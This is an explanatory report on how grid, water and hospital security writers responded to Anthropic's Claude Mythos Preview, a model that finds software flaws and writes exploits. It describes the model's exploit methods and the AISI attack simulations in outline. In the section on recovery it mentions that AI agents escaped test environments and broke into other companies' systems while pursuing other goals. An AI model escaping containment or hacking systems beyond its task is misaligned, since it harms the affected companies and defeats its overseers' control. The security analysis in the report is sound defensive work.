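# How the power, healthcare and crypto sectors reacted to Claude Mythos Preview

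## What did Anthropic announce in April 2026?

On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an artificial-intelligence model that can find security flaws in software and write the code to attack them, and declined to release it to the public. Over the next two months, trade magazines, security bodies, law firms and crypto-security writers told the operators of power grids, hospitals and decentralized finance (lending, trading and similar services run by programs on a blockchain) what the model meant for them. Many urged a move from periodic patching, in which an organization installs software fixes on a fixed schedule, such as monthly or at planned outages, to continuous remediation, in which it finds, ranks, fixes and rechecks flaws as they appear. How urgent that change is depends partly on what the model could really do, which people disagreed about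 from the first week.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post that accompanied the announcement, that Anthropic did not train it specifically to attack software, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. They expect such models to favor defenders in the long run but warn of a rough period first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's response, a program of the same name that gave roughly fifty organizations access to the model for defensive work, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. Anthropic said it aimed to offer "Mythos-class models" generally once it had safeguards that block their most dangerous outputs. Commentators soon used that phrase loosely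 for any model about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and attacking flaws.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. One of the announcement's best-documented vulnerabilities is in FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers and other computers.

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel on different files, reading the code, guessing at vulnerabilities and running the program to test their guesses. A final copy checked whether each reported vulnerability was real and important. After several hours and hundreds of files, this process found a 17-year-old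 mistake in the FreeBSD code that shares files over a network. A routine copied part of an incoming message into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. The mistake was a zero-day, meaning that FreeBSD's maintainers did not know about it and had no fix.

An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access, cause damage or steal. The researchers had asked for exploits to help them sort the serious reports from the minor ones, and Mythos Preview wrote one, without human help, that gave an outsider complete control of the server. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the flaw harmless from the source code alone, because FreeBSD has a standard defense against this kind of mistake. The working exploit showed that the defense did not cover this code.

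The finder of a flaw next discloses it privately to the software's maintainers and gives them time to write a patch, or correction. The FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, wrote the missing length check on March 24, and a colleague added it to the system two days later. That same day, FreeBSD (2026) published a security notice that credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" and gave the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the industry's catalog of vulnerabilities. The notice is inconsistent about whether an attacker had to log in first. One paragraph refers to an "authenticated user", but another states that no login was needed. Anthropic and markj, in describing the fix, both say that no login was necessary.

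These fixes don't protect a server until its owner installs them. FreeBSD had no workaround, so administrators had to install the update and restart the machine. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. To test how much that helps, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 as likely to be exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000, while a skilled researcher has historically needed days or weeks per flaw. The model may have relied partly on memory, since in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs of the same flaws. Still, for an organization that patches monthly, this experiment is probably more worrying than any of the famous old bugs, because faster exploit writing leaves less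 time to install a fix before an attack.

### Three flaws and what they gave an attacker

Anthropic's announcement led with three other examples, and they differ a good deal in how dangerous they were.

OpenBSD is an operating system known for security and often used in firewalls and routers. For 27 years it had contained a mistake in a networking feature that lets one computer tell another which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The code checked one end of the range that the other computer reported but not the other, and a sufficiently extreme value there crashed the whole machine. An attacker could remotely and repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. That could bring down a company's network, but it would not let the attacker read files or take control. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, notes that the developers fixed the mistake with three lines of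 code and labeled the patch a "reliability fix", and doubts that such a crash ever occurred in practice. In *OpenBSD Errata*, bluhm (2026) announced the patch on March 20, though the patch file from OpenBSD (2026) is dated March 25. Either way, users who installed updates promptly were protected about two weeks before the flaw made headlines.

The second example was in FFmpeg, a library many programs use to encode and decode video. Testers have long fuzzed it, which means feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. According to Anthropic, fuzzing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. FFmpeg keeps a table of which section of a picture each small block belongs to, and one number in that table means "no section". Ordinary video divides a picture into only a handful of sections, so the line does no harm. A picture with tens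 of thousands of sections pushes the count up to the reserved number. The program then treats an empty place as a real one and writes outside its allotted memory. An attacker could crash the program this way and overwrite a few bytes. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical and think it would be hard to build a working exploit on it, so the example is weak evidence of danger, though it is good evidence that the model notices things that fuzzing misses.

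The Linux example was the most serious. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and it keeps ordinary users away from its core, the kernel. Mythos Preview got past that barrier with exploit chains, in which an attacker uses several vulnerabilities in sequence to achieve what none allows alone. For example, Linux places its kernel at a random position in memory, so a flaw that lets an attacker alter kernel memory is of little use without a second flaw that reveals where things are. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. These attacks require some existing access to the machine. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defenses kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

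### What the OpenBSD flaw cost to find

Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000. The one run that succeeded cost under $50, and the popular claim that the OpenBSD flaw cost $50 to find counts only that run. The researchers write that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because they had no way to know in advance which run would succeed.

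Plura makes the opposite simplification and treats $20,000 as the price of this single flaw, although the same thousand runs produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about forty, the search cost at most $500 per finding. Most of the findings were presumably less serious than this flaw, which was the worst the model found in OpenBSD. The FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs. These sums appear to cover only running the model, not the specialists Anthropic hired to check the model's reports. They are small for a large software company or a well-funded criminal group, but a hospital or utility should expect such a search to cost at least thousands of dollars.

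### The British test

By mid-April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had independently evaluated Mythos Preview on two kinds of task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* first describes "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

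Those exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI had therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

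The test was easier than a real attack. AISI placed the model inside the network and told it to attack. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once given access, but that it could not tell from the test how the model would do against well-defended ones. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involved operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to interfere with machinery.

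In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. Both networks were still undefended. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April result.

The model also did better when more money was spent on running it. AISI found that it was still improving when it reached the spending limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies meter use. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) reports the writer Drew Breunig's inference from this that, to secure a system, defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them.

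### Alarm or advertisement?

Some people saw the announcement as marketing. Trent wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos* that a product "too dangerous to release" was "catnip for tech media". The investor Marc Andreessen asked whether the real reason was that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a general release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, sets this suspicion beside reports of frequent outages and rationing at the company. By contrast, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the restriction on the first day. No public information that spring could settle Anthropic's motives, and the company could have been both short of computing power and worried about misuse. It was easier to check whether the model was as capable as Anthropic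 claimed.

Skeptics most often cited evidence from AISLE, a security company that sells a rival approach. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the faulty FreeBSD code to eight small, cheap models, and all eight detected the flaw. Results varied on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, with one small model reconstructing it in full and another judging the code secure. But Fort had isolated the relevant code and explained its context, which removes much of the work of a search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection, and Fort concedes that the test does not show small models finding and exploiting such flaws from start to finish. After publication, a reader tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then repeated the check on six models, and only one recognized the repaired code as safe every time. A tool that unreliable would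 overwhelm maintainers with false alarms. AISLE's *System Over Model* later reported that small models could find real flaws in a whole codebase without being told where to look. If that result holds up, it answers part of the objection.

Anthropic did not report how often the model flags sound code. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie asked for this figure and called the announcement a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported a different measure, that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. False alarms are rare for memory errors like those above, because a separate tool confirms each crash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparable check for logic flaws, where a program runs smoothly but permits something its designers meant to forbid. Outsiders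 also had to take most of the model's findings on trust, because more than 99% were still unpatched and therefore secret.

The same essay overstates one result in Anthropic's favor by saying that Mythos Preview built 181 "usable attacks" on the Firefox browser from flaws it had found itself. In fact, the earlier Opus 4.6 had found those flaws, Mozilla had already patched them in the next version, and the exploits ran in a test setup without some of the browser's main protections. Mythos Preview still produced far more working exploits than Opus 4.6, which had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

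It also fits the fullest review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the review on June 11. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not say how large the advance was in finding flaws. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw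 no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools. Stronger models have followed, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in the same week as Epoch AI's review.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, raised an objection that none of these tests could resolve. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the industry had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don’t fix." This is a fair point about defenders, but organizations can tolerate unfixed flaws partly because turning one into an attack takes skill and time, and the evidence for a jump in capability was strongest in writing exploits.

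## What were electricity and water companies told to do?

Electric utilities leave many software flaws unfixed, partly because they can often update the computers in a substation or power plant only during a planned outage. In April 2026, Aaron Larson, executive editor of the trade magazine POWER, warned them that this was becoming too dangerous. His article, *Project Glasswing: What Power Companies and Grid Operators Need to Know*, draws on Anthropic's announcement and posts by several companies in the program. It lists five reasons why the power sector is especially exposed and recommends eight steps in response.

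One reason, according to Larson, is that months or years pass between finding a flaw in control equipment and installing the fix. Another is that many substations and control rooms run software from years or decades ago, when security was not a main concern. Utilities are also connecting more equipment to networks, such as smart meters and the inverters that link solar panels to the grid, and all of it contains code that may have flaws. Their employees may be using AI tools near sensitive systems without approval. Finally, an attack on a utility can cut off power, whereas an attack on a bank mostly costs money. Larson grants that none of these problems is unique to energy and bases the argument on their combination.

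### From an office computer to a circuit breaker

Larson names three kinds of control system that attackers might take over. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from substations and other equipment spread over a wide area, and lets control-room operators send commands back, for example to open a circuit breaker. A distributed control system (DCS) does similar work within one site, such as keeping a power plant's boiler and turbine within safe limits. An energy management system (EMS) is control-room software that uses SCADA readings to work out the state of the whole grid and helps operators decide how much each plant should generate.

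Intruders often reach these systems through ordinary office computers, as in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which Larson cites. According to ASIS International's *Cyber Pulls the Plug* (2016), attackers emailed an infected Excel spreadsheet to employees, who opened it despite a warning. The malware installed backdoors on the network that let the attackers send commands to industrial controls and damage computers to slow the recovery. About 225,000 people lost power, according to ASIS International's *Power Play* (2017). In July 2023, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, told a congressional subcommittee that no cyberattack had yet caused a loss of power in North America.

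Attackers can also get in through suppliers' remote connections. A May 2016 article in POWER described plants where an operator turned a physical key to let a supplier's technicians connect. Staff routinely forgot to turn it back, so the plant's systems stayed connected to the supplier's network for months.

Once inside, an intruder may not need another exploit. POWER's February 2014 issue explained that most industrial control products could not restrict changes to authorized people, so anyone who could communicate with one could alter it. The security firm Digital Bond had tested several programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run individual machines, and found that an outsider could change their settings or built-in software. Newer products may be better protected, but utilities keep equipment for a long time.

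This makes zero-days in the controllers less important than Larson's article suggests. A model like Mythos Preview would help an attacker more with breaking into the ordinary computers that connect the office to the controls. The model's Linux exploit chains would not get an intruder from one network to the next, though Larson calls them exactly the kind of attack path that could compromise a utility's control systems. The closest test of the whole route is the British AI Security Institute's "Cooling Tower" simulation, which the newer version of Mythos Preview sometimes finished, though with no defenders present.

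### Larson's eight actions

Larson told power companies to do the following:

1. List every piece of software in both IT and OT, including the software built into devices and any open-source components, and start with systems that connect the two.
2. Bring the monitoring of IT, OT, physical security and cloud services together on one platform.
3. Assign staff to follow Project Glasswing's publications, and apply for access to AI tools if the company maintains open-source energy software.
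4. Patch faster, especially on internet-facing systems and anything that touches grid control. Where a patch has to wait, use compensating controls, which are safeguards such as isolating a device on the network.
5. Ask vendors whether they scan their products with AI and how quickly they issue patches.
6. Adopt AI tools that find flaws, spot unusual activity and respond to attacks.
7. Treat the mandatory grid standards as a minimum and prepare for more regulation.
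8. Train grid engineers in security and security staff in control systems.

The inventory belongs first because a utility that doesn't know which open-source components it runs can't tell which fixes it needs. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* later estimated that Mythos Preview had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects. Asking vendors questions takes little effort, and it matters because a utility usually depends on the vendor to repair the vendor's code.

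Other items suit large companies better. *Grid Security* (2026), an issue brief from the American Public Power Association (APPA), notes that hundreds of community-owned utilities serve fewer than 2,000 customers each. Larson hopes that AI tools will make security expertise affordable for smaller utilities. They may someday, but a utility with so few customers would probably struggle to run a unified monitoring platform, let alone judge which AI products work.

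### Where the figures came from

Larson supports the advice with four main figures, all from companies that sell security products or services. Several appear in POWER without their original context.

The most prominent claim is that the fastest AI-assisted attacks already go from first access to data theft in 25 minutes. That number came from a test by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (Rubin, 2025) attributes it to "a controlled experiment" by Unit 42, the company's research and incident-response team. *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) describes the experiment as a simulated ransomware attack that used AI at every stage. Larson took the number from Palo Alto Networks, whose chief executive, Nikesh Arora, had also presented it as a fact about real attacks in *Weaponized Intelligence*, an essay from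 the week before Anthropic's announcement.

Unit 42 also has figures for real attacks. In the fastest quarter of the more than 750 incidents it handled between October 2024 and September 2025, attackers reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). A February 2026 press release from the security company CrowdStrike describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes, and by May Palo Alto Networks was advertising an even shorter time in the title of *39 Seconds* (2026). Larson therefore did not exaggerate how fast a theft can be, but the 25-minute figure was not measured in attacks by criminals using AI.

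A real AI-assisted attack took longer than the simulated theft, but it was a broader job, so the two times are not strictly comparable. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker who used AI agents to break through a company's defenses layer by layer. The breach took under 10 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). Unit 42 thought human attackers would need about two weeks. That is a large speedup, and the case is a better guide than the simulation to what a utility might face.

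Larson also concludes from the 25 minutes that "the window between vulnerability discovery and exploitation has effectively collapsed," which doesn't follow because the 25 minutes begins when the attacker is already inside. An attacker could spend a month writing an exploit and still steal the data within 25 minutes of using it. The figure is a reason to detect intruders faster, while the case for faster patching depends on how soon an exploit follows the discovery of a flaw. Anthropic's experiment with known Linux flaws would have supported Larson's advice better.

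A quick theft of office files also does not mean that an attacker could quickly damage a power plant, as Larson suggests. According to the 2014 POWER article, only the difficulty of learning to communicate with a control system was holding attackers back. AI may well make that learning easier, but the 25-minute test did not measure whether it does.

Larson also says that in 75% of breaches, companies had logs that should have caught the attack, but the signals were scattered across separate tools. This figure comes from Rubin's report on 500 major incidents in 2024, which found "evidence in logs" in 75% of them and blamed divisions between systems for the failure to detect it. Evidence in logs doesn't establish that the logs should have caught the attack, because investigators who know a break-in happened can recognize traces that looked like normal activity at the time. The sample also includes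 only organizations that needed Unit 42's help, so it leaves out attacks that ordinary logging stopped.

Palo Alto Networks sells the remedy for scattered logs, a unified security platform, and Larson repeats its sales argument almost word for word. Arora wrote, "Consolidation is not a modernization preference. It is a prerequisite." In POWER, Larson called a unified platform "no longer a modernization preference; it is a prerequisite for survival". Utilities do have reason to compare signals from IT and OT, since an attack like the one in Ukraine crosses from one to the other. But a platform that collects data from both also connects them, so a utility has to make sure that attackers can't use it to cross between them.

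The third figure comes from CrowdStrike, whose summary of its *2026 Global Threat Report* says that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. This counts attacks by groups that use AI, and some of those attacks may have involved little or no AI. Larson reports the figure correctly at first, but by the end of the article he calls it an increase in "AI-assisted attacks".

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, supplied the fourth. In *Building AI defenses at scale*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, writes that an AI system cut the time the company's engineers spend analyzing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. Larson calls AWS the benchmark that utilities should aspire to. Herzog's figures don't measure how many attacks the engineers catch. AWS also designs and runs much of its own technology, whereas a utility may have equipment from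 many makers, acquired over decades. The post also offers a two-month free trial of an AWS security-testing product.

Larson's clearest mistake is telling utilities that more than 1,800 "unauthorized" AI applications run in typical enterprise environments. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), CrowdStrike said that it had discovered more than 1,800 AI applications "across customer environments". Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Redefines Cybersecurity Architecture for Autonomous AI* (2026) explains that this is the number of different applications across CrowdStrike's whole customer base, with nearly 160 million copies in all. CrowdStrike gave no figure for a typical company, and it described much, but not all, of the software as unapproved. Larson had reported the figure accurately earlier.

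These companies benefited from the alarm. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge* reports that Mythos turned AI security into "an immediate buying event" and that CrowdStrike had record growth in new customers. The figures may still be accurate, but a utility should ask for better evidence before buying a platform because of them. The advice to list software, isolate critical systems and patch faster would be sound without any of the four.

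### What the grid standards require

Larson describes NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards as "a regulatory floor, not a ceiling". The minimum for patching, set in NERC's *CIP-007-6*, is quite low. Rosemond restates the rule as current in *Security Patch Management*, a 2026 guide from the Texas regional grid body.

A utility must name the sources it watches for security patches. At least every 35 days, it must check the patches released since its last review and decide which apply to its systems. It then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch, write a dated plan for reducing the risk, or revise an existing plan. The plan must include a timeframe, but the standard sets no maximum, and a designated senior manager can approve an extension.

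If a vendor releases a patch just after a utility's review, the utility can wait almost 35 days to look at it and 35 more to act, so the flaw may legally stay open for about 70 days. Even then, the utility only needs a written plan and can install the patch later. An attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could study the same patch and might have an exploit within a day or two.

Much of the grid is outside even this rule. It covers only systems that NERC classes as high- or medium-impact, based on how much harm their loss could do to the bulk electric system (roughly, the large power plants and high-voltage lines). In 2023, the head of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves the standards in the US, said the "vast majority" of bulk-system assets were low-impact, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*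 (2023). Most local distribution equipment is exempt too. ReliabilityFirst, another regional grid body, points out in *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) that the rule applies only after a vendor releases a patch. It therefore does not cover zero-days. ReliabilityFirst advised utilities to track all vulnerabilities anyway.

The standard allows utilities to move faster than it requires, but it may direct effort to the wrong places. Before Mythos Preview appeared, a commentator on Energy Central, an industry website, argued that checking every product every 35 days makes sense for software that often needs patches but wastes time on products that seldom do, and wanted a rule based on risk. That argument becomes stronger if AI greatly increases the number of patches, because staff will have less time for routine checks that find nothing.

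Regulators have approved new standards, but they designed them for other problems. On March 19, 2026, FERC approved revised versions of eleven CIP standards, which take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The revisions are meant to let utilities use virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) advises utilities to extend their patching programs to those simulated computers.

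Low-impact systems are also getting more protection. Rules on vendors' remote access to them took effect on April 1, 2026, six days before Anthropic's announcement. In March, FERC (2026) had approved a further standard, CIP-003-11. It requires authentication of remote users and intrusion detection for externally connected systems, according to Fortress Information Security's *April 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026). Controlling who can get in may protect a small substation more than a patching deadline would, because some controllers do little to check who is sending them commands.

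### A calmer notice for water companies

On April 16, water companies heard from WaterISAC, the water sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which members exchange security warnings. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) described the model as a change in the speed and scale of existing threats, "not a completely new class of attack". It said members should expect more frequent urgent patches and perhaps more attempts to exploit zero-days. WaterISAC mainly worried about whether members' patching, vendor management and incident response could keep up.

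This was a better reading of the evidence than POWER's claim that AI had permanently changed the security landscape. It also fits the AI-run intrusion that Unit 42 later investigated, where the attacker's techniques were not especially new but the agents carried them out much faster. WaterISAC was less careful about timing. It wrote that the time between finding a flaw and weaponizing it had "collapsed into hours", but the estimate it cited from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry group) and the SANS Institute (a security-training organization) was "hours or days".

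The notice contained little about water itself. WaterISAC cited reporting that power, telecommunications and finance were the most exposed sectors, and added that water and pipelines also faced a notable risk because they rely on old operational technology. It referred members to an emergency briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance for practical steps, which was written mainly for chief information security officers. A small water company without such an officer would have learned that the threat was speeding up, but not which of its pumps or controllers to check first.

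The electricity sector has an equivalent body, the E-ISAC, which NERC operates. Neither the E-ISAC nor NERC seems to have published a statement about Mythos Preview that spring, and no individual utility seems to have responded publicly either. They may have discussed it privately. The E-ISAC's 2026 information-sharing guide says a strict code of conduct protects what members share and keeps it separate from NERC's enforcement work. APPA's public June brief on grid security does not mention AI. It asks Congress to renew an information-sharing law and grants for smaller utilities, and to delay new incident-reporting requirements. Outsiders therefore know much more about what writers and vendors told electric companies than about what the companies thought of it.

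### The case for using the model on the grid

Anna DeMeo argued in Forbes on April 28 that the grid needs a model like Mythos Preview as much as it should fear one. *Mythos Is The AI The Grid Should Fear* (2026) starts with the 2003 Northeast blackout, when a failed software alarm left operators without warning of an overloading power line. Within two hours, outages were spreading through the grid, and 50 million people in eight states and Canada lost power. DeMeo puts the damage at $6 billion and links 11 deaths to the outage. The software failure was accidental, but DeMeo fears that an attacker with a Mythos-class model could cause something similar on purpose.

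The example shows why the screens matter, but it makes the attack look easier than it would be. By DeMeo's account, the failed alarm hid an overloading line but did not cause the overload. An attacker would have to hide a problem the grid already had, or cause one and hide it. DeMeo's other example is closer to what intruders have done. Volt Typhoon, a China-linked group, stayed inside a Massachusetts electric utility for ten months, long enough to copy network diagrams and sensor data, without cutting the power.

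DeMeo argues for using the model because more than 3,000 American utilities run a patchwork of software from different decades, and people have never had time to examine it all. A model that can search old code tirelessly could do so. This is plausible, given what Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD and FreeBSD. But it had the source code for those searches, and vendors maintain much of the grid's software, so they would have to run many of the searches or allow others to. Utilities would still have to install the fixes. DeMeo acknowledges that the work can't proceed "utility by utility, budget cycle by budget cycle", but does not say who should coordinate it or pay for it.

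### Preparing to recover

Later in 2026, POWER published *Minutes to Exploit, Months to Recover* by Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at the power equipment supplier Siemens Energy. The piece gave more weight to what happens when prevention fails. By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems while pursuing other goals. Simonovich called these incidents near-misses for critical infrastructure.

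The title refers to Simonovich's contrast between AI, which can discover and exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, and infrastructure companies, which take months to discover and recover from an incident. Simonovich gives no source for the 15 minutes. Palo Alto Networks' *Year of the Defender* gives a similar figure, saying that attackers can scan for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its discovery, but scanning only shows which machines might be vulnerable. Mythos Preview's search of FreeBSD took several hours. The contrast with months would hold even if the attack took a day.

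Simonovich agrees with Larson that every step of patching must become faster, from writing the fix to testing it with real equipment and deploying it. But Simonovich expects many vendors to protect their current products and abandon older versions, leaving a "glut of unsupported software and firmware". Utilities will not get patches for those systems, so they can only use compensating controls, such as firewalls, separate network segments and lists of approved programs, until they can replace the equipment.

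In case an attacker gets through anyway, Simonovich recommends that utilities routinely save copies of their systems in a known-safe condition, so that engineers can restore them, and keep a record of normal behavior to check repairs against. APPA's brief describes a Cyber Mutual Assistance Program, modeled on the way utilities lend each other crews after storms, whose 200 members serve more than 85% of US electricity customers. Outside crews still need clean files to restore from, and those may be hard to identify after an intrusion like the one in Massachusetts. If an attacker has been in the network for ten months, any backup from that period may contain the attacker's changes.

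## What did hospitals and their security advisers conclude?

Hospitals received a gloomier warning than water companies had. In May 2026, Health-ISAC, the health sector's counterpart to WaterISAC, and the laboratory-testing company Quest Diagnostics warned in a white paper on Mythos Preview that attackers could have similar tools before the end of the year. Hospital security leaders mostly agreed that they would have to patch faster, but some added that they would never fix every flaw and had to plan for intruders getting in.

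### What the white paper rests on

Health-ISAC announced the paper on May 12 in a bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), which describes it as joint research into what AI that finds flaws by itself means for health care. The research appears to have been a review of published evidence. Project Glasswing seems to have had no healthcare members at the time, and the test results that TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reports from the paper come from Anthropic and Britain's AISI.

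Most of the paper's claims about the model's abilities come from Anthropic, including that the model found thousands of serious flaws and outperformed Claude Opus 4.6. The independent evidence comes from AISI, which tested the model in a simulated attack on a company network. TechTarget's account mentions that Mythos Preview completed the attack, but not that it failed in most attempts or that the network had no defenders.

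The paper also says that people with little security training used the model to produce working exploits overnight, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*. This claim also comes from Anthropic. AISI tested what the model could do alone, which is not quite the same as what a novice could do with it. A novice with a working exploit would still need to find a hospital computer it works on and know what to do once inside.

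The rest is judgment. The bulletin concluded that criminals might misuse the model as they had misused earlier security tools, that Chinese companies would soon match it, and that similar tools would spread online. None of the bulletin's four key findings is about hospitals in particular. The argument that hospitals face a "systemic shift in risk" depends on those predictions and on the familiar fact that hospitals run a lot of old software and can't safely go without it for long.

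### The comparison with Cobalt Strike

Health-ISAC's main historical example is Cobalt Strike, a program that security teams use to imitate an intruder on their own networks. Criminals have abused it since its release in 2012, including against healthcare organizations. TechTarget reports that real progress against this abuse came only in 2023, when Health-ISAC, Microsoft and Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, seized internet domains that the criminals used. The paper also mentions Brute Ratel, a similar but newer product that criminals have adopted.

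The comparison holds in one important way. A tool that shows defenders their weaknesses can show them to attackers too, and a company that sells or lends it can't be sure who ends up using it. At least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The group apparently meant no harm, but it got in within weeks of the announcement, when only about fifty organizations had access.

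But Cobalt Strike, unlike Mythos Preview, runs on the user's own computer, so a thief can use a stolen copy for years and pass it on to others. Mythos Preview runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and users only send requests and receive answers. If Anthropic discovers that someone is using another person's login, it can close the account and check what the intruder asked for. The intruder would keep any exploits the model had already written, but could not get more. To get the equivalent of a stolen copy of Cobalt Strike, a thief would need the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

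A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model itself, by training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The *July Cyber Briefing* (2026) from Clearwater, a healthcare security consultancy, describes an operation linked to the Chinese company Alibaba that used 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to extract its skill at finding flaws. According to Just Security, restricting Mythos Preview may slow such copying but won't stop its abilities from spreading.

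Some companies also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The newsletter essay *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* judges one such model, V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to be behind Mythos Preview on security tasks, but not hopelessly so. It cites an assessment that found V4-Pro promising for finding flaws but in need of extra software built for that purpose.

Cobalt Strike is therefore a poor guide to what happens if someone misuses a Mythos Preview account, but a better one to what happens when a downloadable model becomes as capable as Mythos Preview. The downloadable model would be harder to crack down on in one respect. Criminals use Cobalt Strike mostly to control computers they have already broken into, so their copies have to communicate with servers outside the victim's network, which investigators can find and seize. Someone who searches code for flaws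 on a private computer needs no such server, so a crackdown like the one in 2023 would have little to seize until the attack began.

### Two forecasts with dates

The bulletin projects that Chinese firms will match Mythos Preview's capabilities "within 6–12 months". Counting from its publication, that means between November 2026 and May 2027. It also projects that unregulated AI models that find vulnerabilities will spread across the internet "by mid-to-late 2026", either because a company releases one without restrictions or because one becomes open source.

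The first forecast was reasonable when Health-ISAC made it. Just Security notes that Chinese companies had repeatedly caught up with American models within months. The gap between American companies was even shorter, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview's April result in AISI's simulation.

The two forecasts don't fit together well, though. The unregulated tools are due first, perhaps as early as mid-2026, before any Chinese firm is forecast to have caught up. For both forecasts to hold, either someone other than a Chinese firm would have to release a model as good as Mythos Preview, or the early tools would have to be weaker. The bulletin doesn't specify how capable they would be. The paper, as quoted by TechTarget, adds that a Chinese competitor was "potentially already operational" and that open-source reconstructions of Mythos were becoming popular. If either was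 as good as the original, the six-month estimate was too long.

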